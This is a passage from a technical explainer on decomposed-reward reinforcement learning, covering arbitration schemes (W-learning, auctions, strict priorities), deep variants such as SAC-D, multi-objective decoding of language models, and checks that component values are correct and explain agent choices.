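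$$W_i(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i(s) + \alpha\Big[Q_i(s,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the subagent's own favourite action, and the inner bracket is the value of what happened. The subagent in control doesn't update its weight. If it did, its weight would fall, because its loss is zero, until another subagent took over, and control would keep switching between subagents forever.

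Subagents don't need access to one another's values or even the same set of actions, since each learns from the effects of the action taken. Humphrys also sketches a proof that the competition in each state ends. A subagent can take over only if its loss exceeds the current highest weight, so every change of control raises the highest weight. This can happen only finitely many times because there are only finitely many expected losses.

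The winner can depend on who starts, however. Humphrys gives an example with these losses:

| | If 1 is in control | If 2 is in control | If 3 is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to subagent 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Loss to subagent 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Loss to subagent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If subagent 2 starts, subagent 1 loses 3 and takes over. It then stays in control, and nobody loses anything. If subagent 3 starts, subagent 2 loses 9 and takes over with a weight of 9. Subagent 1 now loses 3, which isn't enough to displace subagent 2. The agent is then stuck with an outcome that is worse for subagent 1 and no better for the others.

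If all subagents share the same actions and report their values, the arbitrator can compare losses directly. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, sets out four such rules, which give these results in the first section's table:

| Name | Chosen action | Bunny's move |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the Best Happiness | Highest single value | North |
| Minimize the Worst Unhappiness | Smallest worst loss | East |
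| Minimize Collective Unhappiness | Smallest total loss | East |
| Maximize Collective Happiness | Highest sum | East |

The last two rules always choose the same action, because a subagent's loss is its highest value minus its value for the chosen action, and its highest value is the same whichever action the agent takes. Both rules therefore describe the adding arbitrator. Minimizing the worst loss can lead to a different choice, as another of Humphrys's examples shows. Four subagents each value their favourite action at 1. They value one action at 0.7, 0.7, 1 and 0.7, and another at 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 and 1. The sums are 3.1 and 3.48, so an adding arbitrator chooses the second action. The worst losses are 0.3 and 0.5, so an arbitrator that minimizes the worst loss chooses the first. This lowers the sum by 0.38 but spares the third subagent a loss of 0.5.

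Humphrys expected such protection to work better than adding. Adding can ruin one subagent's plans to satisfy the majority, and it may leave the agent dithering between goals. The thesis compares several rules on a simulated house robot with eight subagents. The best scores were 13.4 for W-learning with local states, 15.3 for choosing the action with the highest single value, and 18.2 for a version of W-learning in which the subagents compare their losses before each action. A single Q-learner scored 6.3. But Humphrys didn't test the sum, so the experiment doesn't show that W-learning works better than adding. A test with these subagents would also have been biased against the sum, because they learned independently and their summed values would have been too high.

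*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) replaces each subagent's tables with two neural networks, one for its Q-values and one for its weights. It balances response time against configuration cost, and starts training the weight networks later than the Q-networks to keep learning stable. Like the original, it chooses the subagent with the highest weight and does not look for the best sum.

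### Auctions

An auction can also give control to the subagent with the most at stake. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026), each subagent has a policy that outputs an action and a bid, and the highest bidder controls the agent for a fixed number of steps. To discourage inflated bids, the method subtracts $\rho$ times the winning bid from the winner's reward. A variant called All-Pay penalizes every bidder.

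A subagent's *control gain* is the difference between what it can expect if it wins the auction and the least it can expect if it loses. In a Nash equilibrium, no subagent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. When only the winner pays and bids can go high enough, the subagent with the largest gain wins in any such equilibrium without random bidding, provided its gain exceeds the next largest by more than $\rho$. In the All-Pay version with at least three bidders, the equilibrium bids are random. The subagent with the largest gain, $G_1$, then wins with probability $1 - G_2/(2G_1)$, where $G_2$ is the second-largest gain, so a subagent with twice the gain of its nearest rival wins 75% of the time.

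Shabadi and Mallik want to maximize the summed reward, but they describe the auction as a greedy approximation. Suppose a robot is feeding cats that leave if they wait too long. One cat alone in a corner has a control gain of 3, and four cats in the opposite corner have gains of 1 each. The auction sends the robot to the single cat, although the other four have more at stake in total, which an adding arbitrator would take into account.

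The researchers tested the method on a 30×30 grid with eight moving cats. The score was the number of cats fed minus the number that left hungry, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Auction, All-Pay | 72.5 |
| Single PPO learner, rewards weighted by urgency | 51.8 |
| Auction, winner pays | 49.4 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 |
| Single PPO learner, plain summed reward | −51.6 |

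The All-Pay auction did best, but a single learner with a well-designed reward matched the other auction. In the Atari game *Assault*, both auctions beat the single learner even though most bids were zero, which made the choice of winner nearly random. Shabadi and Mallik suggest that this advantage may come mainly from splitting the objective. They didn't test an arbitrator that adds values, so the results don't show whether bidding is better than adding.

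This auction still needs a common unit, because multiplying a subagent's rewards by ten also multiplies its control gain by ten. *Auction-Based Scheduling* (2023) avoids the need for one by giving two policies limited budgets. The higher bidder acts and pays its bid to the other, so neither can stay in control indefinitely. The aim is to satisfy two pass-or-fail objectives, so there is no summed reward to maximize.

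### Auctions and payments that aim at the best total

*Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020) describes an auction whose equilibrium is exactly optimal. Each possible action has at least two identical bidders, and all the bidders work for the same reward. The winner pays the second-highest bid and receives the environment's reward plus the discounted highest bid at the next step, as if it were selling the new state to the next winner. Each bidder's best strategy is to bid what it expects to receive, which at equilibrium is the optimal Q-value of its action. The winner pays this full value because its duplicate bids the same amount.

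The highest bid is therefore for an optimal action. If the sums in the first section's table were the optimal joint values, the bidder for east would bid 1.1 and win. But the method achieves this by giving every bidder the total reward, so it decentralizes the choice of action without combining separate goals.

Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008), in *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, use payments in a hierarchy, where a parent task hands control to a child task and gets it back when the child finishes. In one of their examples, a vehicle has to leave a room and drive to a goal. A child that learns only to leave the room takes the nearest door without refuelling. The vehicle runs out of fuel in the next room, after which every move carries an extra penalty of 10, and its total reward is −50. Refuelling first would give 3.

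The parent can prevent this by paying the child a subsidy for ending in a good state $e$:

$$\text{subsidy}(e) = V_{\text{parent}}(e) - \min_{e'} V_{\text{parent}}(e')$$

where $V_{\text{parent}}$ is the value of a state to the parent. States with more fuel earn a larger subsidy, so the child learns to refuel. In return for control, the child pays the parent its own expected value, which includes the subsidy. The method aims at the best total reward that the hierarchy allows. It found that policy in the refuelling task, but Schultink and colleagues don't prove that it always will, and in a larger taxi task it did not do significantly better than a method without subsidies. Its tasks run one after another, so it doesn't directly solve the bunny's problem of choosing one action for two goals at once.

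### Strict priorities

Sometimes no gain in one goal should make up for a loss in another. A designer might want a robot never to hit an obstacle, however much time it saves. A large weight on safety doesn't guarantee this because, as Rietz and colleagues point out, a low-priority subagent with large enough rewards can still outweigh it. Their method, prioritized soft Q-decomposition, ranks the subagents and lets each one choose only among actions that are good enough for those above it. Subagent $i$ permits an action $a$ if

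$$\max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \varepsilon_i$$

The threshold $\varepsilon_i$ limits how much value the subagent can lose by the choice. In the first section's table, suppose AvoidWolf has priority and its threshold is 0.3. It permits south, which it values at 0.7, and east, which it values at 0.5. FindFood prefers east to south, so the bunny goes east. With a threshold of 0.1, AvoidWolf would permit only south.

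Rietz and colleagues write this rule as a sum. They replace each higher-priority subagent's value with 0 if the action is permitted and minus infinity if it is forbidden, then add the lowest-priority subagent's ordinary values. No finite reward can make up for minus infinity. The method therefore maximizes a sum of transformed rewards, and generally not the sum of the original ones.

The agent learns the top-priority task first, without restrictions. It then learns each lower-priority task using only the actions that all higher-priority tasks allow. Rietz and colleagues prove that this converges to the optimal policy for the restricted problem when the values are stored in a table. Their learners also earn a reward for acting randomly, which helps them find many near-optimal actions, leaving more choice for lower-priority tasks.

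In the main comparison, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. All the methods that learned avoidance first had mastered it before training on the goal, but only prioritized soft Q-decomposition kept collisions at zero throughout that training. The five alternatives, including a version of Q-decomposition that added the original values, failed to keep avoidance as the priority. Some reached the goal faster by going through the obstacle. Prioritized soft Q-decomposition also kept a simulated robot arm out of a forbidden region that an agent that used added values moved through.

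Combining separately learned values already prevented collisions in the navigation task, but the agent sometimes got stuck inside the U-shaped obstacle because the values for reaching the goal were based on being able to go straight through it. Further training on the permitted actions corrected these values, using only data from the earlier training.

With priorities, the subagents don't need a common unit, though some judgments about scale remain. When FindFood has the lowest priority, its scale doesn't matter because it only ranks the permitted actions. But AvoidWolf's threshold is in the units of its own values. If a programmer multiplies AvoidWolf's rewards by ten and leaves the threshold at 0.3, AvoidWolf loses 2 instead of 0.2 by going east, and the bunny has to go south. Rietz and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and say that suitable ones can be hard to estimate with neural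 networks. They suggest examining the values in a few important states and choosing a threshold that excludes the unwanted actions.

A threshold that looks small can also allow large losses over time, because it applies separately at each step. If AvoidWolf's values are those of its own best policy, a loss of up to $\varepsilon$ per step can add up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, the total loss can reach 3, almost three times the difference between a capture and a safe step.

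## Using neural networks and checking the values

The guarantees for the joint-greedy update and local Sarsa apply only when the values are stored in tables, and tables don't work when the state is a camera image or the exact position and speed of a spacecraft. A neural network can handle such states, but its estimates are never exact, so an engineer who uses one has to check whether the component values are right.

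### The joint-greedy update with networks

Juozapaitis and colleagues built the joint-greedy update into a DQN. Each component has a network $Q_i(s,a;\theta_i)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta_i$, and the networks can share their first layers. The agent stores its transitions and learns from random batches of them. It also keeps an older copy of the parameters, $\theta_i'$, for valuing next states, so that the targets stay still for a while. For each stored transition it computes

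$$g = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_i Q_i(s',a';\theta_i') \qquad\qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',g;\theta_i')$$

and then uses gradient descent to reduce each component's loss over the batch:

$$L(\theta_i) = \sum_{\text{batch}} \big(y_i - Q_i(s,a;\theta_i)\big)^2$$

If the episode ended at $s'$, the target is just $r_i$. From time to time the agent copies its current parameters into $\theta_i'$. For comparison, the researchers built deep versions of independent Q-learning and local Sarsa, which differ only in the choice of $g$.

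The components' targets still add up to the target that an ordinary DQN would compute from the same summed values. With tables, that made the split agent equivalent to a single Q-learner, but with networks it doesn't. Suppose one component's estimate is 3 too high and another's is 3 too low. A DQN that predicts only the total has zero loss, whereas the split agent has a loss of 9 + 9 = 18 and changes both networks. The components also stop sharing a learning rate in practice. Adam, the optimizer that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, which depends on the size of the component's reward.

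When Q-learning uses a neural network, each update also changes the values of other states, so even the sum can settle on wrong values or diverge. The proof that each component converges also requires the summed values to get close enough to the true values that the joint-greedy action stops changing. In Lunar Lander, where one action lasts a fraction of a second, the best two actions often have nearly the same value. A network with a small permanent error may keep switching between them, so the policy that the components evaluate keeps changing.

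Fatemi and Tavakoli go further and say that a single channel's values have no meaning of their own, because the sum determines the next action. This warning is reasonable for a network whose policy never fully converges, but it is too strong for tables, where Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component's values converge too.

The deep joint-greedy update can still produce good play. Fatemi and Tavakoli tested a version with one channel for gains and one for losses on 55 Atari games with sticky actions. Its average score was competitive with that of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. The earlier method they improved on had the same two channels, so the improvement came from how they transformed the values, not from the split.

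### Critics that evaluate one policy

An arbitrator can compare every action when there are only four moves, but a robot that sets the force in each joint has infinitely many actions. Actor-critic methods handle this by training two networks. The *actor* is the policy, which takes in the state and outputs an action or a probability distribution over actions. The *critic* learns from rewards to estimate Q-values for the actor's current policy, and the actor shifts its actions in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

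MacGlashan and colleagues give a short recipe for splitting the reward in such a method. The critic gets one output per component, each output learns from its own reward, and the agent adds the outputs before it improves the actor. Every component uses the same next action, which the agent draws from the actor:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,s')$$

As under local Sarsa, these targets add up to the usual target for evaluating $\pi$ on the total reward, so the component values can be added. Unlike Sarsa, the method can reuse old transitions, because it draws $a'$ from the current actor instead of using the action the agent took next. But the actor keeps changing, so the sum is accurate only to the extent that the critics have adjusted to the current actor.

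They applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that also rewards the policy for acting randomly. Their version, SAC-D, treats this bonus as one more component of the reward. A naive version did significantly worse than SAC, and they found two changes necessary.

To limit overestimation, SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values. Suppose one critic assigns two components values of 5 and 1, and the other assigns them 3 and 4. Taking the lower value for each component gives 3 + 1 = 4, although the critics' own totals are 6 and 7. SAC-D instead picks the critic with the lower total and uses all its values, so the total is 6.

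The second change, SAC-D-CAGrad, deals with components that pull shared parameters in different directions. It uses conflict-averse gradient descent, which reweights the components' gradients to favour the component that would otherwise improve least.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the versions on eight simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander, a two-legged walker with and without obstacles, and a four-legged "ant". They trained each version ten times per task, using settings published for SAC. Overall, SAC-D-CAGrad did slightly better than SAC, although its scores varied more. On the walker with obstacles, it did much better than SAC.

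SAC-D without the gradient method did about as well as SAC on most tasks but failed on the ant. Even an untrained ant rarely falls in a way that ends the episode, so the stored transitions contained few such endings. Each one made a large difference to every component's value, and the resulting errors destabilized learning. Removing these endings from the task made the gap between SAC-D and SAC much smaller.

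The gradient method makes training much slower. On the walker with obstacles, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142 and SAC-D-CAGrad only 26. An engineer might therefore start with SAC-D and add the gradient method only if the components' errors differ greatly in size.

Researchers have also used component critics to decide what a robot should learn first. *AHRS*, the method in *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, gives each reward component its own branch of the value network. All the branches evaluate the policy that PPO is training, so their values can be added. But the actor learns from a weighted sum, and the weights change during training. Every 100 rounds, the language model GPT-4o uses each component's recent returns to choose a formula for the weights. One formula favours components with high and steady returns, and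 another favours those improving fastest. GPT-4o also writes one extra reward before training starts.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks with legged robots, robot hands and a drone. Averaging the changes in total reward over the tasks gives:

| Version | Average change from PPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o picks the formula, with extra reward | +6.5% |
| GPT-4o picks the formula, no extra reward | +4.3% |
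| One formula designed by people | +1.0% |
| Formula picked at random | −1.6% |

Splitting the critic evidently wasn't enough, since the agent with random formulas did worse than plain PPO. The experiments didn't include a split critic with fixed, equal weights, so we can't tell from them whether the split helps without a schedule.

### Adding values to guide a language model

One can also treat a language model as an agent. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next piece of text. Separate scoring models reward the finished response for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Some recent methods train a value model for each quality and add the values during generation. The sum makes sense only if every value is estimated for the same policy writing the rest of the text.

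Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) meet this condition in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. They have an unmodified model, the *reference model*, write several responses to each prompt. Each value model learns to predict one quality's final score from an unfinished response. All the values therefore predict the scores the reference model would get if it finished the response, so a weighted sum of them is the reference model's value for the weighted reward, apart from prediction errors.

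To generate text, the reference model proposes 16 continuations of 16 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The arbitrator keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of values and repeats the process. In the main method, RMOD, the weights shift at every step towards whichever quality is doing worst. Changing the weights doesn't require retraining, because the values depend on the reference model and not on the weights.

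The arbitrator gets one round of improvement over the reference model, much as the hybrid reward architecture gets one round over a random policy. The reference model is a far better starting point, but the values still ignore the choices the arbitrator will make later. Suppose an opening leads to an excellent answer only if the next block is exactly right, and the reference model writes that block one time in 16. The value model gives the opening a 6% chance of success, but an arbitrator that can choose among 16 proposals and recognize the right one would succeed 64% of the time.

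Son and colleagues compared their method, RMOD, with two that combine models tuned separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, one by averaging their parameters and the other by combining their predictions of the next token. Both combined models did worse on the lower of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores than a method that added the shared-policy values with equal weights. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because choosing among 16 continuations takes extra computation. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 0.32 for the unmodified model.

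When GPT-4o judged the responses, RMOD beat the reference model on the weaker quality for 59.1% of prompts, and equal weights did so for 57.6%. With about a thousand prompts, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so most of the benefit seems to come from adding the values together rather than from how RMOD weights them.

*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of value model. An explicit one gives each possible next token a score. An implicit one scores a token by the difference between the log-probabilities that a tuned model and an untuned model give it. If the tuned model learned to earn one reward while staying close to the untuned one, this difference measures how good the token is when the tuned model writes the rest. Adding the implicit scores from models tuned for different qualities repeats the mistake of independent Q-learning. Each model would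 finish the text differently, so the sum isn't the value of any one way of finishing it.

Xie and colleagues found that adding the predictions of several value models gave relatively poor control over the balance between qualities. Mismatched policies are one possible reason. Xie and colleagues instead averaged the value models' parameters, which produces a single value model and saves memory.

Averaging the parameters of separately tuned text generators has its own problem, which they illustrate with two rewards on a plane:

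$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2 \qquad\qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The best points for the separate rewards are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their midpoint is (2, 0). But the best point for an equal mix of the rewards is (2, −0.6), because the second reward penalizes errors in $y$ four times as heavily as the first. The mixed reward is −3.5 at the midpoint and −2.6 at the best point. One remedy is to tune each model on a mixture of the rewards from the start. If one model is tuned on 60% of the first reward and 40% of the second, and the other model on the reverse, the average of their best points is about (2, −0.58).

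Adding the two rewards at every point would find (2, −0.6) exactly. This example involves only one choice, so the two objectives cannot conflict over later decisions.

### Comparing predictions with returns

The first check on a trained agent is whether it earns the reward it predicts. An engineer turns exploration off, lets the agent act, and compares the summed Q-value at various moments with the discounted reward that follows. The waiting agent from the section on independent learning would fail this check, since it predicts 1.62 and earns 0. If outcomes are random, the engineer has to average over many runs.

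Time limits can distort the comparison. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that earns a steady reward forever gets about 5% of its return after step 300, so cutting the episode off there would make accurate predictions look about 5% too high. With a cutoff at 1,000 steps, the missing part is negligible. For SAC-D, the engineer also has to leave the bonus for randomness out of the predictions or add it to the returns.

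Each component's predictions need to be checked against its returns, because errors in different components can cancel when the values are added. In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues found that most components' predictions matched their returns, but the prediction for the landing bonus went flat near the end of a game while the return kept rising. The simulator gives the bonus many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent observes changes in the meantime, so the network could not predict how soon the bonus would come.

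The researchers added an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. They trained two new value models on 2,000 recorded games, one with the counter and one without, and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The counter reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between prediction and return from 0.52 to 0.996. The landing bonus is 100 points, so an error of 5.61 would have been easy to miss in the total.

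Checking the signs of the values takes even less computation, because it needs no extra games. A component with only penalties can't have a positive value, and one with only bonuses can't have a negative value. Juozapaitis and colleagues found very large positive values for penalties, such as the one for speed, in their independent Lunar Lander agent. They traced the problem to the Adam optimizer, which can push some values slightly above zero early in training. The agent then uses these values as targets for other states, and the error grows. Independent learning probably makes this worse, because each component takes the highest of its own next values and so tends to pick those with the largest upward errors.

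MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in the crash component, whose values hovered around zero after the agent had learned to land. They limited its targets to zero or below and penalized positive predictions. This fixed the signs and made the values easier to interpret, without affecting how well the agent learned to land. The researchers suggest that it might also improve performance in harder tasks.

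### Re-estimating the components under the final policy

A component's predictions can differ from the returns because it learned the value of the wrong policy or because its network can't represent the right values. To tell which, an engineer can freeze the policy, play new games with it, and train new critics on those games. If the new critics match the returns and the old ones don't, the old ones were evaluating a different policy or hadn't finished learning the current policy's values. If both sets fail in the same place, the network probably lacks an input, as it did after touchdown in Lunar Lander.

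Juozapaitis and colleagues did an exact version of this in Cliffworld, the grid on which they compared the three learning rules. The grid is small enough that they could calculate what the agent's greedy policy actually earned from each component at each stage of training. The average difference between learned and calculated values fell almost to zero for the joint-greedy and Sarsa agents but stayed large for the independent agent.

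Re-estimating the values can also lead to a better policy. If the waiting agent never takes a goal, the correct value of waiting is 0 for both subagents, instead of 0.90 and 0.72. With the corrected values, taking goal 1 has the highest sum, so the agent would stop waiting if it chose greedily again.

### Looking for states where the agent waits or circles

An agent can match its predictions in most states and still get stuck in a few, so the engineer should also look at where it spends its time. In a world without chance events, an agent with a fixed policy that returns to exactly the same state will repeat its path forever, so a single repeat proves there is a loop. With noise or continuous states, the engineer should look for long stretches with little movement and no reward.

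Juozapaitis and colleagues found such a state in Cliffworld. The independent agent stands directly below the treasure and could get it by moving up. Instead it moves right, bumps into the wall and stays in the same cell until the episode ends.

The agent's component values explain why it keeps bumping into the wall. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so the gold subagent's value for moving up is zero. Its values for the other three moves are positive because they include the expected reward from collecting the gold later. If the treasure is the larger of the two on the map, worth 15, then with a discount of 0.99 a wasted step lowers the treasure subagent's value only from 15 to 14.85. An expected reward from gold of more than 0.15 is therefore enough to keep the agent at the wall. The values are the same after each bump, so the agent repeats its choice and gets neither gold nor treasure.

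(The paper's text puts the penalty for meeting the monster at −20, but the caption under the map has −2. Meeting the monster also ends the episode and loses the treasure, so the best route avoids it either way. The number could still matter to someone reproducing the Sarsa agent, which moves at random now and then and has more reason to keep its distance if the penalty is 20.)

An agent can stand still even when its subagents didn't learn independently. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a walking robot that stands still early in training although its critics all evaluate the same policy. At that stage the robot falls far more often than it walks, so the penalty for falling dominates its decisions and makes it less likely to try walking.

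The two agents' behavior looks alike, but their component values differ. The Cliffworld agent predicts gold that it never gets, while the walker correctly predicts almost no reward for moving forward. Changing the learning rule would help the Cliffworld agent but not the walker. For the walker, the researchers started the weight on falling at 0.01 and gradually raised it to about 1, and the walker made significantly more progress early in training.

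An agent can also fail by finishing too soon. In Lunar Lander, the independent agent learned to crash, either by flying out of the frame or by toppling over. Its component values favoured leaving the engines off to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The crash penalty of 100 should outweigh these, but the crash subagent's values were probably based on being able to fire the engines at the next step, so leaving them off for one more step barely lowered those values. Unusually short episodes are therefore as important to check as long waits.

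### Changing the discount factor

If the agent waits or circles, retraining it with a lower discount can help show whether attractors are the cause. The waiting agent takes goal 1 once the discount drops below about 0.56. In Cliffworld, wasting a step lowers the treasure subagent's value by 0.15 at a discount of 0.99, by 1.5 at 0.9 and by 7.5 at 0.5. A lower discount also shrinks the value of gold several steps away, so at some discount the agent should stop bumping into the wall and take the treasure.

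Lowering the discount also changes which policy is best, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the waiting comes from the way the subagents learn. The engineer can control for this by training a second agent with the joint-greedy update at the same discounts. If the independent agent waits only at high discounts and the joint-greedy agent never waits, the way the subagents learn is the cause.

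This check works best for short tasks. If a spacecraft needs 200 steps to land, even a perfectly trained agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would have almost no reason to land.

### Explaining a choice

Once the component values have passed these checks, an engineer can use them to explain why the agent prefers one action to another. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the second action's component values from the first's. Here are some invented differences for a lander that fires its main engine when it could have done nothing:

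| Component | Engine minus no engine |
|---|---|
| Speed | +5.0 |
| Distance to the pad | +3.0 |
| Crash | +1.0 |
| Fuel | −5.5 |
| Angle | −0.5 |

The differences add up to +3, so the agent fires. With many components such a list gets long, so the researchers shorten it to what they call a *minimal sufficient explanation*. The disadvantages here add up to 6. The smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is speed and distance, which total 8, so the explanation leaves out the crash component. It also shows why both advantages are needed, since without distance only 5 would be left, and the fuel disadvantage of 5.5 alone would outweigh that. The lander therefore fires to slow down and get closer to the pad, despite the fuel it uses.

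In the real game, these explanations showed that the terms for speed and distance almost entirely determined the agent's choices near the landing pad, even though a programmer had added those terms only to guide learning. An engineer might have expected avoiding a crash to matter most there.

MacGlashan and colleagues found much the same with a measure they call *influence*, which suits continuous actions. A component's influence is how much removing it from the sum changes the direction in which the actor would adjust its action. A component with a large value has no influence if the value is the same for every action. In their Lunar Lander agents, the terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. Those terms are meant to guide the agent, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but a mistake in one of them could make the agent steer badly even if the rewards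 for landing and crashing are right.

Wrong component values can make an explanation misleading even when the agent's choice is correct. In the bunny's table from the first section, east beats north by 0.9. FindFood contributes −0.2 to this difference and AvoidWolf +1.1, so the bunny goes east to avoid the wolf. If a network overestimates FindFood's value for east by 1 and underestimates AvoidWolf's by 1, the sum doesn't change and the bunny still goes east. But the contributions become +0.8 and +0.1, so the bunny appears to go east for the food. An engineer who believed this might lower the weight on food to make the bunny bolder, but that would make it more cautious.

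Comparing summed predictions with returns can't catch this error, because the sum is correct. Watching the agent act normally may not be enough either, since an explanation also depends on the action the agent rejected. To test an explanation, the engineer can make the agent take the rejected action once, then let it follow its own policy, and compare each component's return with its prediction.
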